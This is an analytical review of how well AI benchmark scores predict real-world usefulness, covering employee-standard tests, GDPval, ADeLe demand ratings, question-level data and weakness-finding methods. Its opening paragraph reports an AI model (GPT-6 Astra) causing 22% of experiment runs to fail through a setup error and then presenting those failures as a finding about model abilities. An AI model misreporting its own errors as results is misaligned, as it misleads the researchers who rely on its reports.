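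In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to work from.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on a newer group of six models. None met the employee standard, including the two in the title, which lead the Epoch Capabilities Index. So even the highest aggregate scores still don't guarantee acceptable work. However, the test is small and covers one organisation, and other employers may accept a lower standard.

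New tasks can lower scores even when the type of work and the standard are meant to stay the same. GDPval is a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations. Mercor, a company that supplies data to AI developers, has written further tasks for it and lists five models' scores on both sets. Fable 5 ranked last on the original tasks, with 78.6%, and first on the extended set, with 65.3%. The other four models scored between 84.5% and 86.0% on the original tasks and 23 to 27 points lower on the extended set. The extended tasks may be harder, but that alone would not move the last model to first place. Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that public benchmarks need replacing, so these figures deserve some caution.

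### Cases where scores track real results

Benchmark scores can be far higher than results in real use and still predict them, if the gap is consistent. If maintainers always accepted half of the changes that pass the tests, a forecaster could halve every benchmark score. METR's results are fairly close to this on average. But GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models, so one conversion factor would not work for all of them. Acceptance may also be rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, although that difference mostly disappears when METR includes only models that were the best of their time.

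AI systems have also improved at paid freelance work. The Remote Labor Index contains real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's and count a project as automated if the AI's work is at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best system automated 2.5% of the projects when the index appeared. Opus 4.8 has since reached 8.3% and Fable 5 15.8%, helped by better software for running them as agents.

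Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed this index, GDPval and a third benchmark of office work. They expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness. But they don't think high scores would mean a model could do a whole job, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

In software, benchmark scores rose while METR's estimates moved from a slowdown to a probable speed-up. At Anthropic, staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of the company's researchers. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Becker and colleagues had already warned that AI can make code longer without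 making anyone more productive.

Most of this evidence compares newer models with older ones. Newer models are better at almost everything, so nearly any test they do better on would appear to track real use. Buyers usually choose between models of the same generation. There is less evidence for that choice, and it is more mixed, as SWE-2's fall and Fable 5's rise suggest.

Scores are most dependable when the test is nearly the same as the job. Epoch AI's evaluation once included a basic chart-making task. Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, so Epoch removed the task and now partly automates that step in its daily work.

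## Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

Few buyers have a benchmark that closely matches the job they want done. The rest need a way to compare what the job requires with what a model can do, using results from tests that may not resemble the job. The most developed attempt is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), published in *Nature* in April 2026 as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) rate questions on 18 scales for what they demand, and score models on the same scales for what they can do. ADeLe is a large-scale version of the capability-oriented evaluation that team member Burden recommended.

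Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues' preprint of the same title (2025) illustrates the idea with four abilities:

| | First ability | Second ability | Third ability | Fourth ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's score | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Question's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |

The forecast is that the model will fail because its second ability is too low for the question. Comparing averages would wrongly forecast success, because the model's average score (2.25) is well above the question's average demand (1.25). The example has every part of an explanation of a failure, including a remedy, which is to improve the model's second ability or make the question demand less of it.

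### Rating the questions

Eleven of the 18 scales cover basic abilities: attention, understanding language, expressing ideas, forming abstractions, picking out relevant information, monitoring one's own thinking, knowing what one doesn't know, modelling other people's minds, and logical, quantitative and spatial reasoning. Five cover knowledge of the natural, social, formal and applied sciences and of everyday life.

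The remaining two are atypicality (how unlikely it is that the question has appeared online, in textbooks or in other tests) and volume (how long a competent person would need). These can make a question harder without requiring more ability. For example, a question with ten simple additions requires no more arithmetic skill than a question with one, but it gives a model ten chances to make a mistake. A separate rating, unguessability, is the chance that a guess will be wrong, so it is 75% for a question with four options.

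Ratings run from 0 to 5, and 5 means "5 or more". Each scale has a rubric that describes every level and gives three examples of each. In one classic puzzle, Sally leaves her marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might get a 4 for modelling other people's minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. To check a sample of 900 ratings (50 per scale), they had five people rate the same items and then agree on a consensus. On an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement, the people averaged 0.83 with one another, and GPT-4o averaged 0.86 with their consensus. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the consensus almost as well (0.83), and forecasts based on its ratings were nearly as accurate,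 so the results don't depend on the peculiarities of GPT-4o.

Agreement shows that people and models read the rubrics in much the same way, but the levels could still be wrong. Zhou and colleagues accept that there is no ground truth to compare them with. The levels are supposed to reflect how rare it is for a person to succeed. At level $l$, a sample of $10^l$ people should have about a 95% chance of including at least one who answers correctly. If $p$ is the share of people who can answer, then

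$$1-(1-p)^{10^l}\approx 0.95,\quad\text{so}\quad p\approx\frac{3}{10^l}\ \text{for the higher levels}$$

About 3 people in 1,000 should therefore be able to answer a level 3 question, and about 3 in 100,000 a level 5 question.

Some ratings are hard to reconcile with this. One question describes a celebrity facing gossip. If she stays silent, people will believe the rumours, and if she denies them, they will spread faster. The test-taker has to choose what follows, and the first option is that she can't stop the gossip from damaging her reputation. The human raters and GPT-4o both gave the question a 5 for modelling other people's minds, but surely far more than 3 people in 100,000 could answer it. GPT-4o answered it correctly. Zhou and colleagues say that in such cases either the human raters and GPT-4o were both wrong or something the scales don't capture affected the result.

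*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) calls the original spacing of the levels a rule of thumb. It tries to improve the spacing by using a language model to estimate what share of the world's population would answer each question correctly.

### From success rates to ability scores

To score a model on one scale, Zhou and colleagues first select the questions on which no other demand has a higher rating. A question with a 4 for natural science and a 2 for logic counts towards the natural science score but not the logic score. They then calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve:

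$$p(l)=\frac{1}{1+e^{k(l-a)}}$$

Here $l$ is the demand level, $k$ is how steeply success falls as demand rises, and $a$ is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. This level is the ability score. (In practice they use the area under the curve, which is almost the same number unless the curve is very flat.)

Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. If $k$ is 1, a model with this ability answers 79% of questions correctly at level 3, 57% at level 4 and 33% at level 5. So an ability of 4.3 does not mean the model can reliably answer questions at level 4.

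An ability score is less sensitive than an average to the mix of easy and hard questions. Llama's natural science score is based on 3,785 questions, 62% of which it answers correctly. Adding 500 more copies of the 699 level 5 questions would lower its average to below 40%, but its ability score would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each level would not change. The factors that researchers find in score tables can also change when new models are added, whereas a model's ADeLe score stays the same because it uses only that model's results.

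But a model's score for an ability can still depend on what else the questions demand. Suppose a model solves 80% of the questions that demand level 4 logic and little else, and 30% of those that also demand level 4 knowledge of natural science. With equal numbers of each, its success rate at logic level 4 is 55%, and its logic score will probably be a little above 4. If four in five of the questions demand both, the rate is 40% and the score will probably be below 4, even though the model is equally good at logic in both cases. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their way of selecting questions makes the scores depend on how the demands are correlated in their collection.

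Scores above 5 are also less certain. The ratings don't distinguish between levels beyond 5, so an ability of 7 is an extrapolation. To fit the curves, Zhou and colleagues assume that success falls to zero by level 20, and they give this assumed point half of the total weight.

Testing a model on all 16,108 questions can be expensive. Zhou and colleagues also offer a set of 6,179 that gives similar profiles, which they made by removing many questions with nearly identical ratings. *Scales++* (2025) also uses the ratings to choose smaller sets of questions.

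### What the benchmarks demand

Researchers can use the ratings to check whether a benchmark measures what its builders say it does. A benchmark is sensitive to an ability if its questions demand a wide range of levels of that ability, and specific if they demand little else. Many of the 20 benchmarks lack sensitivity, specificity, or both.

One of them, the Civil Service Examination, is supposed to measure logical reasoning, but its questions also demand considerable amounts of nearly every other ability on the list, except spatial reasoning and the ability to express ideas. A model with good logic might still fail a question because it lacks some piece of knowledge or misunderstands the text. Three tests of reasoning about time (TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA) have a different weakness, which is that their questions cover only a narrow range of difficulty levels. They therefore provide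 little information about models whose ability is far above or below that range.

Zhou and colleagues also rated 12 benchmarks that developers often cite as tests of reasoning. GSM8K, the school mathematics test, demands only low levels of reasoning. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, demands a lot of knowledge but mostly moderate levels of reasoning. Its harder subset, GPQA Diamond, demands more knowledge but slightly less reasoning.

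BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the replacement for BIG-bench Hard, mostly demands reasoning at levels 3 and 4. Zhou and colleagues think it is hard mainly because it requires long answers and covers many unfamiliar kinds of problem. If so, a model's low score may have little to do with weak reasoning, and training the model on harder logic problems might improve the score little.

Demand levels can also explain scores that seem to conflict. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 scores near the maximum on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easier part of OlymMATH (a set of olympiad-style problems) and 13.3% on the harder part. The first and last scores could be cited for opposite conclusions about whether the model can reason. Many more questions in the harder part demand level 4 reasoning, around the level where this model's success rate falls fastest. A modest rise in demand can therefore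 cause a large drop in its score, while a much stronger or weaker model might lose less than 10 points.

The best use of the ratings so far is to describe a benchmark's content. They do this in much more detail than labels such as "reasoning" do, and anyone can inspect the rubrics and dispute a rating.

### Profiles of 15 models

Zhou and colleagues measured the abilities of six OpenAI models, from Babbage-002 to o1, five Llama 3 models, and four small Qwen models trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size. Reasoning models did better at logical and quantitative reasoning, as expected, and they also did better at picking out relevant information and modelling people's minds. In both the Llama and the Qwen families, the largest model was only slightly better than the second largest.

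Some of these scores are based on far fewer questions than others. For the OpenAI and Llama models, the score for knowledge of applied science is based on 7,023 questions, compared with 343 for modelling other people's minds and 290 for expressing ideas, which has only one question at one of the levels. The surprising result about modelling minds is therefore tentative, and Zhou and colleagues advise caution about it.

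The ratings did not work as intended for spatial reasoning. On questions where no other demand was rated higher, models did not tend to do worse as the spatial rating rose. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of suitable questions. Until more are added, a low spatial reasoning score is a poor explanation of why a model failed.

### Predicting which questions a model will get wrong

For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor to predict success from the 18 demand ratings and the unguessability rating. The assessor is a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees. They compared it with two assessors that use the question's text. One is a random forest that represents the text by averaging the embeddings (numerical codes) of its words. The other is a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to predict success.

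In one test, the assessors were trained on the model's results on other questions from the same tasks. In the others, Zhou and colleagues held back whole tasks or whole benchmarks. They also had GPT-4o rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, and trained an assessor on that rating alone. The table gives AUROC, with calibration error in brackets. Both are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

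| Test | 19 ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama | One difficulty rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.838 (0.011) | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.840 (0.043) | 0.729 (0.001) |
| New tasks | 0.811 (0.024) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.788 (0.075) | 0.704 (0.043) |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 (0.038) | 0.480 (0.114) | 0.692 (0.121) | 0.699 (0.090) |

The 0.011 and the figures for word embeddings and fine-tuned Llama come from the preprint, and the rest come from the *Nature* supplement. Two captions in the supplement appear to swap the results for new tasks and new benchmarks, but the preprint and the supplement's other tables support the order given here.

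On familiar tasks, an assessor trained on the demand ratings was no better than the fine-tuned Llama at ranking successes above failures, but its calibration error was about a quarter as large. Once the ratings existed, training the assessor took 4 seconds on a laptop processor, while fine-tuning Llama took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

The ratings had a clearer advantage on new benchmarks, and they again helped calibration most. The fine-tuned Llama's probabilities were off by 12 points on average, and those based on the demand ratings by 4. The gap in AUROC was smaller, with 0.747 for the demand ratings and 0.692 for Llama. At 0.747, the assessor still ranks a failure above a success in about a quarter of pairs.

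Holding back a whole benchmark tests prediction on new tasks better than holding back one task does. MMLU-Pro accounts for 14 of the 63 tasks, so an assessor predicting results on the MMLU-Pro physics questions may have been trained on results from the chemistry questions.

The single difficulty rating did surprisingly well on new benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.699, slightly above the fine-tuned Llama's and only 0.048 below that of the full set of ratings. Much of the ratings' ability to predict failures on new benchmarks may therefore come from differences in general difficulty between questions. The full set was considerably better calibrated, but better calibration doesn't show which ability a model lacked on a particular question.

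Some of the AUROC may also come from telling easy tasks from hard ones. Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions correctly in one task and 30% in another with the same number of questions. An assessor that knows only these two averages has an AUROC of 0.81, although it can't distinguish between questions within either task. The 20 benchmarks range from simple date arithmetic to olympiad mathematics, so the 0.838 in the table is not directly comparable with the 0.7 that Pacchiardi and colleagues' best assessors reached within MMLU-Pro.

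Microsoft's summary of the research, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This appears to be a misreading of the AUROC on familiar tasks, which was 0.882 for GPT-4o and 0.870 for the Llama model. GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.852 on new tasks and 0.826 on new benchmarks. AUROC also differs from accuracy. For example, a forecast that o1 will get every question right is correct 84% of the time but has an AUROC of 0.5.

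### Weaker forecasts for reasoning models

Forecasts for reasoning models lost the most accuracy on new benchmarks. For o1, the AUROC fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, close to the fine-tuned Llama's 0.704. For the two largest Qwen models, the single difficulty rating had a slightly higher AUROC on new benchmarks (0.703 and 0.710) than the full set of ratings (0.691 and 0.703). These differences are small and may be due to chance. But the detailed ratings added least for reasoning models, and today's leading models are all reasoning models.

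Zhou and colleagues suggest that accuracy drops on new benchmarks because their own question set covers too few combinations of demands and has very few questions hard enough to challenge the best models. They expect that a better set could bring accuracy on new benchmarks up to the level on familiar tasks, which is plausible but still a hypothesis.

The shortage of hard questions is a bigger problem now than when Zhou and colleagues did the research. The strongest model they tested, o1, already did fairly well on many level 5 questions. Today's best models would probably answer most of the collection correctly, so their ability scores would depend heavily on extrapolation. Anyone can add higher levels to the scales, which Zhou and colleagues say don't saturate. But a set of questions can saturate, and then the scale is little help until someone writes harder questions. The researchers propose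 a second rubric that would divide the current top level into levels from 5 to 10 and above.

### Whether the ratings explain failures

The preprint describes comparing abilities with demands as *causal* explanation, which goes further than the evidence. The *Nature* version, as quoted in Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, says more generally that the method addresses the lack of explanatory and predictive power in current evaluation.

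The accuracy of the random forest is not direct evidence for it, because the random forest never compares a model's abilities with a question's demands. It learns which ratings tend to go with failure for a given model. Zhou and colleagues tested the comparison itself with a formula that needs no training. Leaving out the term for guessing, the forecast for a question with $n$ demands is

$$S=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma(a_i-d_i)^r\right)^{1/r},\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

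Here $a_i$ is the model's ability on scale $i$ and $d_i$ is the question's demand. Each $\sigma$ is the chance of success if only that ability mattered. The number $r$ sets how these chances combine. If $r$ is 1, the forecast is their ordinary average. If $r$ is very negative, the forecast is close to the smallest of them, so one weak ability is enough to cause failure.

In the example with four abilities, the separate chances are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. Predicting failure because of the second ability means using only the smallest chance, 12%. But of the three values of $r$ that Zhou and colleagues report (0, 0.25 and 1), 0.25 ranked successes and failures best. With that value, the forecast for the example is 57%, which makes success slightly more likely than failure. The formula's average AUROC was 0.757, compared with 0.838 for the random forest on familiar tasks. Comparing abilities with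 demands therefore helps to predict failures, but the results do not support the example's rule of using only the smallest chance.

A failure is also hard to attribute to one missing ability, because the demands tend to rise together. The demand for forming abstractions correlates above 0.8 with two of the others. When Zhou and colleagues used only six of the ratings, including unguessability, the assessor's AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.742, almost the same as with all of them. The other ratings apparently add little to the prediction because the six carry much of the same information.

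Features other than ability also account for part of the success. With only atypicality, volume and unguessability, the AUROC was 0.742 on familiar tasks and 0.644 on new benchmarks. Without those three, it was 0.827 and 0.731, so the ability and knowledge ratings contribute a good deal of their own.

The main reason to doubt the causal claim is that Zhou and colleagues rated existing questions without varying their demands, so they could not separate the effects of demands that tend to occur together. They also note that two very similar wordings of a question would usually get the same ratings, even if a model answers only one correctly. The ratings therefore can't explain why a change in wording makes a model fail.

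Zhou and colleagues come closer to an experiment when they discuss *The Illusion of Thinking*, a much-debated 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues. That paper made puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi harder by adding pieces. Reasoning models did well up to a certain size and then failed, which Shojaee and colleagues took as evidence that the models can't really reason. Zhou and colleagues rated the puzzles and found that the reasoning demands stayed within a narrow range while volume varied widely, so they attribute the failures mainly to volume. This is a reasonable criticism of the original conclusion, but the ratings for atypicality, attention and understanding language also varied widely, so the puzzles don't isolate volume either.

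A better test would use pairs of questions that differ in only one demand. A researcher could use a model's profile to predict the level of that demand at which it should start to fail, then check whether it does. *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean project, does part of this. It rates 7,340 questions from three benchmarks for the knowledge they require and for how hard it is to apply that knowledge to the case described. It found that 61.7% require specialised professional knowledge, but 61.1% require only recalling a fact or rule. The project then changes benchmark questions in controlled ways to compare models while holding the required knowledge constant.

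### Extensions to workplace tasks and to tendencies

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies the ratings to jobs, which is closer to what a buyer needs. It warns that the profiles describe models on their own, whereas companies increasingly use models inside software with memory, planning and tools. Such software can make up for a weakness, for example by keeping track of things the model can't currently see, so that the model doesn't have to remember they are still there. The model's profile might then predict failures that don't happen.

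Some failures may also come more from a model's tendencies than from its abilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues for measuring these tendencies, or propensities, as well. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) provides rubrics and computer-generated questions for 28 of them, such as how strongly a model prefers to get a reward sooner. Each question suits a range of levels of the propensity, such as −2 to +3. The paper checks whether a rater assigns the range that the question's generator intended, but it does not yet measure the propensities of any AI system.

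## Finding weaknesses from question-level results

Rating every question for the abilities it demands is a large project. Looking for patterns in existing results takes less preparation, but testers first have to publish those results question by question. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) asked AI researchers to do so.

One of their examples is a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In another example, an AI system was better overall than six radiologists at screening for breast cancer, yet it missed some cancers that all six had found, and the researchers could not easily explain why.

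Burnell and colleagues want researchers to break results down by features that are likely to affect performance, and to build benchmarks in which those features vary systematically. They also want researchers to publish every system's result on every question, along with the question's labelled features. They praise HELM for releasing such results and criticise BIG-bench's leaderboard for giving a sports task as much weight as a causal reasoning task. They cite an earlier analysis which found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. Researchers get little credit for the work of preparing these records, and many fear that others will find flaws in their systems or publish a discovery first.

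### How much question-level data exists

Researchers can now get far more of this data. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. AIMS's *Measurement Data Bank*, a larger collection from Stanford, lists 92.1 million responses to 8.4 million questions from 270 benchmarks.

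These totals overstate how useful the data is. About 14% of the Stanford collection's questions come from one dataset, NaturalReasoning, which has answers from only one Llama model and no grades. Many of the other datasets also cover only one or a few models. Graded answers from one model can show where that model fails, but not whether other models fail there too.

Testers also store results in incompatible formats. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) counted 31 formats and designed a shared one in *Every Eval Ever*. One file describes a test run, including who ran it, the model, the settings and the scoring method. An optional second file holds each prompt, answer and score. By May 2026 their public repository contained over 200,000 aggregate results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. But 71% of the runs come from alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, and papers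 often print only averages. So far fewer runs in the repository have question-level results than have overall scores.

The settings can change the score. Researchers have reported both 63.7% and 48.8% for the same Llama model on MMLU because they used different testing software. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 of HELM's tests and compared the results question by question. On one reasoning task, HELM's official records for the Pythia models contain empty answers, which scored zero. In the reruns, the models gave answers and scored low, but above zero. Someone searching the official records for weaknesses could therefore mistake a software fault for a complete inability to reason.

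### Weaknesses that appear by chance

Burnell and colleagues warn that splitting results into small groups can produce chance findings. They advise researchers to use many varied questions, choose the important features in advance and correct for the number of comparisons.

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, whatever the subject. A researcher sorts 4,000 questions into 200 skill groups of 20, and calls a group weak if the model gets 10 or fewer right. The chance of this happening in any one group is

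$$\sum_{k=0}^{10}\binom{20}{k}\,0.7^{k}\,0.3^{20-k}\approx 0.048$$

The researcher should therefore expect to find about 10 groups that look weak (200 × 0.048 = 9.6), even though the model has no particular weaknesses. Each would pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance, and the researcher could probably think of a plausible reason for each with little effort.

Now suppose the model really is weak in 10 of the 200 groups, where its chance of success is 40%. The same rule catches about 8.7 of them, but it also flags 9.1 of the other 190, so about half of the reported weaknesses are false. A common fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of groups. The researcher would then call a group weak only if the model got 5 or fewer questions right. This removes nearly all the false alarms but catches only 1.3 of the 10 real weaknesses.

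Testing with new questions is a better solution. If the researcher gives the model 20 new questions from each of the roughly 18 flagged groups and reapplies the original rule, about 7.6 real weaknesses and 0.4 false ones will remain. This takes only about 360 extra questions.

Chance can also make useless training look effective. In the example, the falsely flagged groups average about 48% at first. On fresh questions they would average 70% even without extra training, so a developer who trained the model on those skills might wrongly credit the training with a 22-point improvement. To avoid this, the developer needs to also test a copy of the model without that training on the same fresh questions.

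### Sorting questions into a tree of skills

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, automate the search for weak groups. On MATH, the competition mathematics benchmark, they found that GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of problems about combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those that use trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships. Their program first builds a tree of skills:

1. A language model describes the skill that each question requires, without mentioning the question's specific content.
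2. Another model turns each description into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar descriptions.
3. A clustering program uses these numbers to divide the questions into groups, then divides each group again, down to single questions.
4. A language model names each branch by summarising the branches below it.

The user then chooses a threshold, such as 60%. Starting at the top, the program looks for branches where the model's accuracy is significantly below the threshold. It reports a branch only if every sufficiently large branch directly below it is also significantly below the threshold. Suppose a model solves 17 of 25 problems in basic operations and 3 of 25 in abstract algebra, for a total of 20 of 50 in algebra. The program doesn't report algebra as a weakness, because the model's accuracy on basic operations is above 60%. It moves down a level and reports abstract algebra.

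The program builds the tree from the questions alone, so a model's failures can't affect how the questions are grouped. But it tests many branches, and Zeng and colleagues don't correct for the number of tests, leaving users to allow for it when they choose the threshold. This makes it especially important to check whether the weaknesses reappear on new questions.

Weaknesses found from question-level results mostly show up again on new questions from the same benchmark. Zeng and colleagues split each of four benchmarks in two, used one part to find weak branches with EvalTree, and tested the models on the other. Accuracy on the new questions from those branches was generally below the threshold used to select them, and stricter thresholds generally picked out skills on which the models did even worse. On the two benchmarks where they compared EvalTree with two other methods, the models did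 worse on the skills found with EvalTree than on those found with the other methods.

The pattern also carried over from MATH to the CollegeMath benchmark, which is good evidence that a weakness can persist across tests of the same subject. It is weaker evidence about new kinds of work, because the program has to place each new question somewhere in the old tree.

A low score on a branch may also mean that its questions are hard for every model. To find what is unusual about one model, a researcher has to compare it with others on the same branch. Zeng and colleagues did this for 64 models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. On a branch about ethical and sensitive communication, GPT-4 ranked well below two much weaker models, Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B. Many of the requests there were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models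 that refused. The tree helped reveal this problem with the voting, but someone had to read the requests to see that the low ranking didn't reflect a weakness in GPT-4.

Of the three methods, EvalTree also has the best evidence that its findings can guide training. Zeng and colleagues had a language model write training questions, some aimed at a model's identified weaknesses and some at general mathematical ability. With the same number of questions, targeted training raised a small Llama model's accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as general training did. Targeted training also worked best for a DeepSeek model on a coding benchmark.

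These gains are in accuracy on the whole test, so they don't show that the particular weaknesses went away. Some of the gains may also come from variety, since training aimed at many specific skills may produce more varied questions than training aimed at one general skill. Variety probably isn't the whole explanation, because training guided by the two rival methods also used specific skills and helped less. Training on randomly chosen branches of the tree would be a good further comparison.

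### Estimating 35 mathematical abilities

EvalTree puts each question on one branch at each level, but many questions require several skills. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a fixed list of 35 mathematical abilities. Of these, 22 are areas of knowledge, such as probability, and 13 are ways of thinking, such as breaking a problem into parts.

A language model marks which of the abilities each question requires. Zhang and colleagues then combine these marks with a record of which questions 41 models answered correctly, and use a version of item response theory to estimate each model's level of each ability, from 0 to 1. For ability $k$, the program calculates

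$$x_k = q_k\,(a_k-d_k)\,c$$

Here $q_k$ is 1 if the question requires the ability and 0 if it doesn't, $a_k$ is the model's level, $d_k$ is how much of the ability the question demands, and $c$ is the question's discrimination. A small neural network turns the 35 results into a probability of success. Its design ensures that a higher level of any ability never lowers the probability.

For a question that no model has answered, the program can't estimate $d_k$ or $c$, so Zhang and colleagues set them to 0.5 and 1. A model with a level of 0.8 in probability and 0.4 in Euclidean geometry then gets +0.3 on a question that requires only probability and −0.1 on one that requires only Euclidean geometry. A model's forecast depends only on the skills marked for each question, so an easy geometry question and a hard one with the same marks get the same forecast.

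Zhang and colleagues tested these forecasts on three mathematics benchmarks by estimating abilities from one and predicting results on another. They calculated AUROC separately for each model, and report a range of 0.77 to 0.86 across benchmarks in their abstract but 0.77 to 0.81 in their detailed results. Both ranges exceed the 0.747 that ADeLe's demand ratings achieved on new benchmarks, but ADeLe's benchmarks covered many subjects. Two of the three mathematics benchmarks are also closely related, since MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

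The paper's baselines are too weak to show that the ability profiles caused this success. One uses only a model's overall accuracy, and another uses a single ability. Both give every new question the same forecast, so their AUROC has to be 0.5. A tougher test would replace each model's profile with the average profile of all 41 models. If the AUROC stayed near 0.8, the marks would mostly be separating topics that are hard for every model from easy ones. That would still help a user decide which answers to check, but the user would learn little about any one model's weaknesses.

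Zhang and colleagues also checked whether different benchmarks give similar estimates of the same ability. For the 19 abilities with more than 10 questions in every benchmark, the median correlation between estimates was 0.66. General strength alone could produce a correlation this high. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests with different content, although they used other models and the figures are only roughly comparable. Showing that geometry is a separate ability would require the geometry estimates from two benchmarks to agree more closely with each other than with the estimates for algebra.

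The other 16 abilities had too few questions in at least one benchmark for this check. Zhang and colleagues found that estimates based on fewer than 10 questions were unstable. The method gave similar AUROCs in physics, chemistry and computer science (0.77 to 0.79). The researchers left training aimed at the weaknesses for future work.

### Modelling how abilities produce success

Labeling a question as requiring geometry leaves out how much geometry it requires and whether another skill can make up for a lack of it. In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) have an expert specify both, and they call the resulting model a measurement layout. *Beyond the high score* (2025) points out that item response theory has to estimate how demanding each question is, while a measurement layout takes the demands as known. A researcher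 can therefore profile a single system without results from any others.

Burden and colleagues applied this to 68 entries in the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest in which a program has to find and reach a reward in a simulated arena. They used 69 tasks and recorded the reward's size, distance and position in each. Leaving out random noise, their layout is roughly

$$P(\text{success})=\sigma(N-d+b)\times\sigma(V-s),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

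Here $N$ is the program's navigation ability and $V$ is its visual ability. The demand on navigation, $d$, is higher if the reward is far away or behind the program, and the demand on vision, $s$, is higher if the reward is small. $b$ is the effect of any preference for turning left or right. The two parts are multiplied, so good navigation can't make up for poor vision. If $N-d+b$ is 1 and $V-s$ is −1, the parts are 73% and 27%, and the chance of success is 20%.

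Burden and colleagues estimate the abilities using Bayesian inference. They start with a wide range of possible profiles, then give more weight to those that fit the program's results. Suppose there are only two equally likely possibilities, weak navigation and weak vision. The program first fails to reach a small, distant reward. This failure is equally likely in either case, so it doesn't help to choose between them. The program then reaches a large, distant reward. If this has a 20% chance with weak navigation and a 90% chance with weak vision, the probability of weak vision rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. A second such success raises it to 95%.

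This method comes closer to an explanation than the others, but only if the tasks vary each demand separately, and most language benchmarks weren't built that way. The expert's rule for combining abilities may also be wrong, which can lead the method to attribute a failure to the wrong ability. In the ADeLe research, for example, a formula that let strong abilities partly make up for weak ones predicted success better than a stricter one.

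*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) tested layouts on language-model agents in social situations where their interests partly conflicted. The layouts predicted scores on held-out tests about as well as linear regression and worse than XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. For some agents, all the methods did worse than the baseline prediction. An interpretable profile may justify slightly worse forecasts, but a profile that can't beat a simple baseline doesn't credibly explain an agent's failures. Neither study used the profiles to guide training, so it isn't known whether training the weak ability would remove the failures.

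### Labour, data and trust in the labels

| Method | Human work | Results needed | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill tree (Zeng and colleagues) | Little, since programs build the tree and find the weak branches | One model's result on each question | A language model |
| 35 abilities (Zhang and colleagues) | Experts review the list of abilities and check a sample of the marks | Many models' results on each question | A language model, with experts checking a random 10% |
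| Measurement layout (Burden and colleagues) | An expert specifies the demands and how the abilities combine | One system's results on tasks that vary the demands separately | In the Animal-AI tasks, properties of the arena |

EvalTree is the easiest to apply to an existing suite and is cheap to run. When each method had to find 20 weaknesses on MATH, the two rival methods cost about 8 and 20 times as much in language-model use. A layout takes the most expertise.

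The Animal-AI labels are the most trustworthy because anyone can measure the distance to a reward directly, unlike the amount of reasoning a legal question requires. Researchers can test a method on artificial results with known weaknesses, as Zeng and colleagues did, but this doesn't check whether the labels are right for real models.

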